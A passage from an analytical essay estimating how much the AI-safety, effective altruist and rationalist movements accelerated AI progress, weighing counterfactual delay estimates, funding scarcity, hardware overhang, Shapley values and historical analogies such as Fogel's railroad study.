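Altman helped to found OpenAI, so he is a good witness to why it started. But Musk testified that his conversation with Larry Page played a large part in the same decision. Some people also trace OpenAI to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. That would still credit the movement, though not Yudkowsky personally. For DeepMind, Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel probably mattered less than the conference that made it possible.

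Shane Legg's case shows how hard it is to trace who got whom interested. He commented on the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong, and he won a prize from Yudkowsky's institute. But he also popularised the term AGI and did his own theoretical work on machine intelligence. He may have come out of the same small scene as Yudkowsky but become interested independently.

Oliver Habryka made a broader claim a week before Altman's post. His organisation, Lightcone, was about to close a Berkeley office it had run for people working on AI risk and related causes, and *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the messages in which he told its users why. Habryka wrote that three overlapping groups had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: AI safety researchers, effective altruists, and the "rationality community" around LessWrong,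 whose members try to reason more clearly. He thought the groups had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He would have preferred a world without any of the three labs, though he was quite uncertain about this.

In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy had already relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of the movement's worries about AI had been to create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the field. Berger did not say Nielsen was right, but he thought effective altruists had given the possibility too little attention.

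Habryka gave some of his reasons in October 2022. He wrote that talk of the danger seemed to have made people more excited about AGI and more eager to race towards it. He also wrote that people who worried about AGI had produced a very substantial part of AI progress, which suggested to him that people who think about AGI all day are better at advancing it than the average AI researcher. Another possible explanation was that the movement attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas, but he thought this somewhat less likely.

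The second explanation would make the counterfactual effect much smaller, because such people might have gone into AI anyway. When he wrote this, Habryka also feared that years of his own work had done harm. He admitted that some of his gloom might come from disliking how his social surroundings had changed.

One reader agreed with him about Anthropic but wanted better evidence about the other two labs. The reader pointed out that even though key people talked at effective altruist events, OpenAI might still have existed without the movement.

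*EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Habryka's claim and accepts it more readily, calling the movements' influence "truly remarkable", though its author was much happier about that influence than Habryka was. The post adds that interest in funding AI safety cannot be separated from AI progress, because without progress nobody would really care about safety. If so, AI progress and worry about AI are linked partly because progress causes worry. That could explain much of the movement's growth after ChatGPT, but not its part in DeepMind's early funding, which came before there was much progress to worry about.

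### From 48 months to 40 years

Habryka gave no number, so a reader asked him for one. The reader had heard part of a conversation in which Habryka seemed to mean more than a decade, not 6 to 48 months. In the discussion under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, participants gave very different figures:

| Who | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| The reader who asked | Less than 48 months, even if the movement gave AI a ten-year head start |
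| A participant "very angry about what happened" | About five years in expectation |
| A participant who called a ten-year average "quite extreme" | About a 3 percent chance of more than a decade |
| A participant who had helped to revive LessWrong | Had thought that people believed in 10 to 40 years |

"In expectation" means the average over all possibilities, weighted by likelihood. An average of five years is compatible with a 3 percent chance of more than ten. If those extreme cases average 15 years, the others must average about 4.7. The last row is one person's impression of what others believed, and nobody in the discussion argued for a number that high.

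None of them published a calculation, but the formula for a permanent rise in input shows roughly what their figures require. If the field's input doubles every year, the movement would have had to multiply it by 32 to gain five years and by 1,024 to gain ten. If input grows by only 25.9 percent a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range for investment, the multiples are about 3 and 10. The movement's own money was far too small to produce any of these multiples, so a gain of five years would have to come from getting other people to start spending earlier.

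Estimates of the delay can also be checked by converting them into rates of progress. AI reached its early 2023 level about 13 years after DeepMind began in 2010. If the same progress would have taken five years longer without the movement, the field would have moved at 72 percent of its actual pace. A ten-year delay implies 57 percent, and a forty-year delay implies 25 percent. A quarter of the actual pace is hard to believe, since AlexNet, the transformer and Nvidia's chips all came from outside the movement. A five-year delay can't be ruled out this way.

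### Why a late start might cost little

The reader who guessed less than 48 months thought the movement had mostly changed when people began to work seriously on AGI, and had changed the date of AGI's arrival much less.

Without the movement, Nvidia would still have made faster graphics chips for people who play video games, and other large industries would still have paid for better chip manufacturing. The reader thought that by 2023 shops would still have sold something like Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, though probably with less of the circuitry that speeds up neural networks. As computing got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try a large model, until one of them got a result that convinced investors. The reader used to do odd AI projects for fun and thought they would have noticed the opportunity.

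The late starters would then have caught up quickly because of a hardware overhang. In a few months, they could have run experiments that nobody could have afforded ten years earlier. Another reply in the discussion made the similar point that, unless hardware stopped improving, computing would become cheap enough for someone to try the methods of 2023 within a decade.

A simple model shows what this argument needs. Suppose AGI requires hardware that will be cheap enough *H* years from now, and also *S* years of research whose steps must happen in order, each building on the last. If research starts now, AGI arrives after *H* or *S* years, whichever is longer. If research starts *D* years late, AGI arrives after *H* or *D* + *S* years. When *S* is no larger than *H*, the late start delays AGI by

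*D* + *S* − *H*,

or by nothing if this is negative. Here are some results for a start ten years late and hardware that is ready in year 20:

| Research that must happen in order | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| 8 years | None |
| 12 years | 2 years |
| 14 years | 4 years |
| 18 years | 8 years |

If a ten-year head start on research brings AGI forward by less than four years, the field must spend more than six years waiting for chips after the ideas are ready.

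The reader thought it probably did. Progress had looked to him like a mixture of trying things at random and using designs that better hardware had made possible, and several designs other than the transformer might have worked about as well. This fits fairly well with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that two changes account for most of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. If only a few ideas matter, the chain may be short. One of the two changes was the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced without any plan to build AGI. Some of the research would therefore have gone ahead on time even if the labs aiming for AGI had started late.

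The model's weakest point is its fixed hardware date. The reader's account of how the movement might have sped up AI includes early labs raising the demand for chips. If *H* would have been two years later without that demand, AGI would come at least two years later, however short the chain of research was. Remmelt Ellen's argument about Nvidia, that the boom in language models paid for better chips, is stronger for the movement as a whole than for GPT-3 alone.

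### Paying for scale before it looked sensible

The lower estimates also assume that somebody would have paid for large models soon after they became affordable. People who argue for a bigger speed-up think almost nobody would have done so, because in the 2010s only people who believed in AGI saw a reason to fund them.

An ordinary company would have spent its money on narrower systems, such as better translation or advertising. DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a general system from the start, so they were willing to spend millions of dollars on a training run before it had any obvious use. Their example then made such spending respectable. In another discussion, a participant argued that the AGI labs had gone against the profit motive in the 2010s, and that most of the effort to reach AGI still came from people who believed in it, even after language models became popular. By this account, no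 major organisation outside the three labs had a serious plan for reaching AGI.

Falling prices give a way to turn this reluctance into time. Suppose a project costs *P* today, a cautious company will pay at most *B*, and the cost halves every *h* years. The company waits

*h* × log₂(*P*/*B*)

years. OpenAI's computing for GPT-3 cost about $49 million, including experiments. The table shows the wait at two rates of decline. The slower rate is an assumption. The faster one comes from Meta's copy of GPT-3, whose final training run cost a seventh as much as OpenAI's about 27 months later.

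| Most that a cautious company would pay | Cost halves every 2 years | Cost halves every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 2 years | 10 months |
| $12 million | 4 years | 20 months |
| $1.5 million | 10 years | 4 years |

A model like GPT-3 could thus have come anywhere from ten months to ten years later. AGI would have been delayed by less, because whoever eventually paid for that model would also have had cheaper chips for the next one. The faster rate is based on a single comparison and includes better software as well as better chips, so it may not hold for long.

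Other companies' behaviour suggests that the bottom row is too pessimistic. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia were paying for larger models before GPT-3 appeared, though they had seen what GPT-2 could do. But Baidu and Google were slow to go further.

The AGI labs may also have kept some replacements out of the field, as Altman said he hoped to do in the October 2022 email that Willison reproduces. If OpenAI did make it harder for other start-ups to raise money, some would have raised it more easily without OpenAI, so the movement's net speed-up would be smaller.

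Belief in AGI probably mattered most between about 2010 and 2020, when investors had little other reason to fund general systems. By mid-2023, a company with no product could raise over $100 million in weeks. The believers had by then supplied the demonstration that everyone else needed, so the size of their effect depends on how much later a similar demonstration would have come without them.

### Researchers who needed no persuading

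One participant in the Lightcone discussion responded to the higher figures by listing people who would have worked on AI even without LessWrong: Ilya Sutskever, Alex Graves, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Demis Hassabis.

The list is convincing evidence that these people did not need the movement to interest them in AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had worked on neural networks for decades, and Schmidhuber helped to invent the LSTM in the 1990s. Sutskever entered the field as Hinton's student. Hassabis already knew what he wanted to build when he spent a year trying to reach Thiel. Deep learning would certainly have arrived without effective altruism or LessWrong, and at about the same time.

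The list is much weaker evidence about who would have paid for very large models. Hassabis had the plan but needed Thiel's money. Graves worked on DeepMind's Atari program, and Sutskever directed the scaling of GPT at OpenAI, so both did some of their best-known work at labs the movement had helped to start. LeCun led AI research at Meta, whose leaders turned down researchers' requests for computing power on GPT-3's scale. Sutskever is perhaps the best evidence for the lower estimates, because he believed in larger models for his own reasons. If OpenAI had never existed, he would probably have stayed at Google and argued for them there, where he would have had more computers but more cautious managers.

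The list makes delays of several decades very unlikely, since the most important researchers would have been working on AI anyway. It does not show whether the delay would have been one year or five, which depends mainly on investors and managers.

### What the movement gave in exchange

The participant who had helped revive LessWrong was surprised that others thought the speed-up was only about five years, because five years seemed a loss that might be worth accepting. The same people who drew attention to AGI had also explained why it might be hard to control. This participant would not give up the whole history of LessWrong to get five years back, but acknowledged that doing so might be the right choice.

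They remembered when the site was nearly dead and it was hard even to discuss whether OpenAI might be bad for the world. Posts had fallen from 3,002 in 2011 to 1,303 in 2016. They guessed that the world would have put about a hundredth as much direct effort into the problem without the people who kept writing to each other there.

Taken at face value, that guess suggests that the extra safety work far outweighs the lost time. Suppose AGI comes in 15 years with the movement and in 20 years without it, and that the yearly amount of safety work is 100 units with the movement and one unit without it. The world with the movement then does 1,500 units before AGI arrives, and the world without it does 20. The movement would break even if it raised the yearly amount by only a third. But this calculation counts all safety work as equally useful whenever it happens. Some of it may have to wait for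 more capable models or take years however many people work on it, and governments also need time to act. The hundredfold figure comes from someone who spent years building the site, and it leaves out the academics who might have taken up the problem once AI became impressive.

The reader who guessed less than 48 months also found it hard to call the outcome bad overall. In exchange for a few years, the world had got several leading labs that at least claimed to take the danger seriously, and the reader expected that people would have cared even less if AI development had started later. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. He has written that OpenAI's launch ruined humanity's chances of survival, and one critic pointed out that, if he is right, the harm from even a small part in making AI safety popular could outweigh all the good the movement has done.

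These arguments are about whether the safety work was worth the speed-up, and they do not change its size. AGI that comes five years early is still five years early if thousands of people have spent the time preparing for it. Safety work affects the speed-up only where it slows AI down, for example by persuading a lab to hold back a model or a government to restrict training. Any such delay has to be subtracted from the movement's total, and the reader who asked Habryka for a number allowed that the total might be negative.

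## Why the estimates differ and are hard to settle

Most of the published figures come from people answering each other online in the months after ChatGPT came out. The table lists them roughly by size. The last three come from the discussion under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

| Who | When | What is removed | What arrives earlier | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | In a later footnote to his 2023 essay | His own work on human feedback and early language models | Powerful AI | A few days |
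| Christiano | Early 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | Early 2023 | ChatGPT's effect on investment and the race | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A critic of Karnofsky | Mid-2023 | Anthropic, over nine months | Advanced AI | 3 to 5 months |
| Cottier | 2022 | Nothing (he compares GPT-3 with what experts could have expected) | A model like GPT-3 | 11 months |
| Greenblatt | July 2023 | Effective altruists and longtermists at OpenAI | AGI | 6 months to 3 years |
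| Ellen | 2025 | OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |
| The reader who questioned Habryka | 2023 | The whole movement | AGI | Less than 48 months |
| An angry participant | 2023 | The whole movement | AGI | About 5 years |
| A more sceptical participant | 2023 | The whole movement | AGI | 3 percent chance of more than 10 years |

Moskovitz and Tallinn gave no figures in weeks or months, but both thought their own money had made almost no difference.

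Both figures could be right, even though five years is several hundred times as long as a few days. Christiano was estimating the effect of his own work over four years, while the angry participant was thinking of everything the movement had done. OpenAI might not have existed without the movement, but it would still have had its researchers and GPT-4 without ChatGPT.

The figures also measure different things. Ellen estimates the delay to a chatbot, and a three-year delay to a chatbot wouldn't necessarily delay AGI by three years, because developers working later can buy cheaper chips.

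Estimates differ much less when two people answer nearly the same question. The midpoints of Christiano's and Habryka's ranges for ChatGPT are 2.5 and 12 weeks, about a fivefold difference. For the whole movement, the highest figure the first reader would accept is only a year below the angry participant's average.

The figures are also useful for different decisions. The two for ChatGPT help in judging whether OpenAI should have held it back. Greenblatt's helps in judging whether effective altruists should have gone to OpenAI as a group, but it is of little use to a single engineer with a job offer. The figures for the whole movement are mostly useful for deciding how much its members have to make up for.

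The rows also can't be added together. The critic attributed most of Anthropic's three to five months to earlier releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Adding Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks to this would give 21 to 38 weeks, but would count some weeks twice.

### How scarce money was

People sometimes disagree even when they are answering the same question. Moskovitz and his critics agree on the size and date of the 2017 grant to OpenAI, but disagree about how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere.

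Small disagreements about the share of the money other funders would have supplied matter most when that share is high. If others would have supplied 90 percent of the $30 million, the grant added $3 million, but at 99 percent it added only $300,000. Two people who both call the money "mostly replaceable" can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of ten. By contrast, raising that share from zero to 50 percent only halves the effect.

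The critic who made the Anthropic estimate distrusts any argument that others would have done the same harmful thing anyway. He thinks such arguments are too certain about what would have happened and leave out side effects, such as encouraging new investors, that are hard to calculate but sometimes visible afterwards. That is a good reason to doubt displacement rates close to 100 percent. But some side effects that reduce the speedup can't be observed. If OpenAI's success discouraged someone from starting a lab in 2018, for example, no estimate would include that lab.

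### Whether early gains last

Other labs matched GPT-3 within a year or two, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. One critic of the labs pointed out that DeepMind and OpenAI had each thought they were building a lead, but others caught up. After OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E, small start-ups had their own within months. The critic concluded that this research had moved the whole field forward without giving anyone a lasting advantage. People who believe in a hardware overhang take the same quick copying as a sign that other labs were nearly ready anyway, so any speed-up would soon have disappeared.

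Both readings fit the facts. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is visible, but the relevant question is how much further along AI is than it would have been without GPT-3. OpenAI's lead can disappear without changing that difference.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* supports the critic. It argues that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". It also reports that OpenAI expected to stay ahead of anyone copying the model for about six months at best. But EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, was defending its own decision to release one, and the 99 percent figure makes that decision look nearly harmless. The figure also fits poorly with Cottier's finding that interest rose most after programmers could try GPT-3.

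How fast a gain fades can turn months into days. Suppose that a gain of *L* halves every *h* years. After *T* years, what remains is

*L* × 2^(−*T*/*h*).

If AGI comes ten years after GPT-3 and Cottier's eleven-month gain halves every two years, AGI arrives about ten days early. If the gain halves every five years, AGI arrives nearly three months early, and if it never fades, the full eleven months early. Two people who estimate "days" and "most of a year" might therefore agree about everything that happened in 2020. Nobody has measured the half-life, *h*, and AI Impacts looked at too few past cases to settle it.

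### How investment becomes progress

Christiano and Habryka nearly agreed on how much investment ChatGPT had brought in, but disagreed about the effect of that money. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for the extra investment by Habryka's weight of three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, so the weight explains much of the gap between Christiano's estimate and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks.

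Christiano said the conversion depends on how fast investment was growing, how much of that growth would have happened regardless, how quickly returns diminish, and how much skilled people matter. He also said he hadn't thought much about his overall estimate.

Greenblatt's views show how much can depend on this conversion. He believes that "if the compute is there, the AGI will come". He imagined chips far beyond what physics allows, and a training run of about 10^50 calculations on all the data people have ever produced and every game ever made. He guessed that the methods of 2023 would have perhaps an 80 percent chance of producing AGI this way, and the methods of 2013 a 50 percent chance.

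Greenblatt called the speed-up from money "relatively tiny" and gave the staff far more credit, though money might be expected to matter more than researchers if computing power matters that much. Computing power could still be that important if the staff mainly persuaded other people to pay for it, as Amodei did when he argued for using all of Microsoft's new chips on GPT-3. The estimate then depends on how long someone else would have taken to make the same argument successfully.

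### Whether rivals react

The estimate for Anthropic depends almost entirely on how OpenAI responded to the company. If OpenAI had ignored it, only Anthropic's own work would have had a direct effect. By the rule of thumb for single payments, Anthropic's first $704 million sped up AI progress by two and a half days. The critic's estimate of three to five months is about 35 to 60 times as long.

Reactions to a release can also limit how much it speeds up AI progress. A participant in another discussion guessed that Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own systems when OpenAI moved first. The same person thought that if ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 had not followed each other so quickly, people might have got used to each small step and never become alarmed. If that alarm eventually leads governments to slow AI down, the slowdown has to be subtracted from whatever speedup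 the releases caused.

### Why individual effects do not add up

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines an agent's counterfactual impact in the usual way, as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent. This definition goes wrong when several people could each have brought about the same result, which philosophers call overdetermination.

Suppose a new lab needs $10 million and would bring AGI forward by 12 months. Two funders are each willing to pay the whole sum. If either refuses, the other pays, so each funder's counterfactual effect is zero. But if both refuse, the lab never opens and AGI comes 12 months later.

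The opposite error appears if the lab needs $10 million and each of them has only $5 million. Either one can then stop the lab by refusing to fund it, so each has a counterfactual effect of 12 months. The two effects add up to 24 months, although the lab sped up progress by only 12.

The Shapley value divides credit for a result so that the shares always add up to the whole. Suppose the contributors join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change that happens when they join. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order. If either funder alone is enough, the first to join gets credit for all 12 months and the second gets none. Each is first in half of the orders, so each averages six months. If the lab needs both, the second to join gets credit for all 12 months, and the average is again six.

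Adding a founder makes the example more like DeepMind. The three people can join in six orders. If the lab needs the founder and at least one of the two investors, the founder completes the deal in four orders and each investor in one. If it needs all three, whoever joins last completes the deal, so each person does so in two orders.

| | Founder | First investor | Second investor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
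| Either investor is enough: counterfactual effect | 12 months | 0 | 0 | 12 months |
| Either investor is enough: Shapley value | 8 months | 2 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| All three are needed: counterfactual effect | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| All three are needed: Shapley value | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 12 months |

Hassabis said he could not have started DeepMind without Gammon, and Mallaby thinks there was no alternative to Thiel. If both are right, the lower half of the table applies, and each investor's counterfactual effect is the whole of DeepMind's early effect, whereas it would be zero if either could have replaced the other.

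Habryka ran into the same problem with his estimate for ChatGPT. He was willing to credit better graphics chips with a quarter of the changes in AI investment that come from successful products, but he didn't expect the shares for chips and ChatGPT to add up to 100 percent, because the two overlap.

The EA Forum post *Shapley values* lists the method's main attractions: the shares add up to the total value, people who contribute equally get equal credit, and funders avoid counting the same impact twice. Sempere recommends it over the ordinary counterfactual, and admits to an enthusiasm "on the verge of partisanship".

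Choosing by Shapley value can lead to bad decisions, though. A critic imagined a project that creates 15 units of value if two donors each give $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5. One of them could instead create 10 units alone with the same money, so the alternative has the higher Shapley value. But if the other donor has already paid, joining adds 15 units and the alternative adds only 10. The critic suggested treating money others have already committed as fixed and dividing up only what is still undecided.

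An investor who knows what the others will do should use the ordinary counterfactual. A group that can decide together should compare what happens if all its members take part with what happens if none do. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit or blame afterwards.

It also requires far more guesswork. With three contributors, you have to know what would have happened with each of eight combinations. The eight main contributions to AI's speed-up, from Thiel's cheque to the staff who followed Anthropic's founders, make 256 combinations, of which only one actually happened.

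### One history and interested witnesses

Howell estimated the effect of grants on energy firms by comparing firms that just won one with firms that just missed. No such comparison is possible for OpenAI's 2017 grant, because it went to a single organization. FTX's collapse might have been a useful natural experiment, but it came so close to ChatGPT's release that the effects of the two are hard to separate.

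Much of the evidence is also private. Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's early records public, but the records of Anthropic's first funding round have not been released, so Tallinn's claim about that round depends on his own account. Even complete records would not settle the claim, because they would list the investors who made offers or refused, but not those the founders never had to ask.

The people who know most about these effects are often defending their own actions. Moskovitz and Tallinn both fear AI and helped pay for it, and the claim that their money was replaceable would clear them of blame. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends several years of his own work. His view that it sped up safety research far more than it sped up commercial use is the most flattering to him, though he gives reasons for it and it may be true.

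Regret can distort an estimate too, and Habryka's doubts about his own work may have distorted his. Ellen openly argued one side, and Altman was answering a critic when he gave Yudkowsky so much credit. Cottier had less at stake personally, although his think tank is close to the movement. He was also the most careful about explaining his method and giving ranges. But he estimated how early GPT-3 came, which is an easier question than how much earlier AGI will come.

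### How well people predicted the real future

People's past forecasts of AI progress give some idea of how far to trust their estimates of what would have happened without effective altruist money and talent. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world politics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies overestimated it a little.

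Todd was among those who underestimated how fast AI would progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve such a problem in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

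Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62 percent and AI scored 82 percent.

Others overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an extremely fast path to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. By July 2026 they put the figure at about 75 percent.

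People forecast well when they could extend a recent trend by a year, and badly when they had to predict when something unprecedented would happen. Guessing when another company would have built GPT-3 or released a popular chatbot is much more like the second task.

The errors can also be large. If progress expected to take ten years goes at 75 percent of the expected pace, it takes 40 months longer, which is more than most of the speed-ups in the table.

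A speed-up is the difference between two dates: when AGI arrives with ChatGPT and when it would have arrived without it. An error that affects both dates can therefore partly cancel out. For example, someone who is wrong about how quickly chips will improve may get both dates wrong by the same amount. But a mistake about who would have replaced OpenAI affects only the date without ChatGPT, so it doesn't cancel out.

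The published ranges look too narrow for this much uncertainty. The top of Habryka's range is only twice the bottom, and the top of Christiano's is four times the bottom. A range spanning at least a factor of ten would be easier to defend.

The forecasters' main mistake also suggests that some of the guesses from 2023 are too high, because a percentage gain saves less time in a faster-growing field. Todd says he went wrong partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who converts investment into weeks of progress also has to choose which trend to assume.

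### Railroads and canals

Economic historians have had more success with this kind of question. In 1964 Robert Fogel estimated how much railroads contributed to the American economy in 1890. Many historians had considered them indispensable. Fogel calculated what it would have cost to move the farm goods that railroads carried that year by river, canal and wagon instead. He included the cost of goods lost on the way and of keeping larger stocks for the winter, when the canals froze. He also allowed for new canals that people could have dug if there had been no railroads.

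Fogel called the extra cost the "social saving" of the railroads, and for farm goods it came to less than 3 percent of national output. If the economy was growing by 4 percent a year, 3 percent was about nine months' growth. The railroads were apparently much easier to replace than their effect on the country suggested, which is a reason to doubt confident claims that OpenAI was indispensable.

But Fogel could look up what it cost to ship goods by boat and wagon in 1890, because both were in use. No such records exist for a lab that might have replaced OpenAI, since it was never founded. Fogel also held the amount of freight fixed and asked what it would have cost to move it another way. The AI estimates are about when something would have happened, which depends on how investors and rivals would have behaved in the meantime. Fogel's critics complained that he had left out similar effects,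 such as the industries that grew up because railroads existed, and in the case of AI those effects are most of what people disagree about.

The closest AI equivalent to Fogel's canal rates is the cost of Meta's copy of GPT-3. Its final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI's. By Fogel's method, building GPT-3 early cost about $10 million more than waiting would have. That calculation leaves out the value of what GPT-3 led other companies to do in the 27 months between the two runs.
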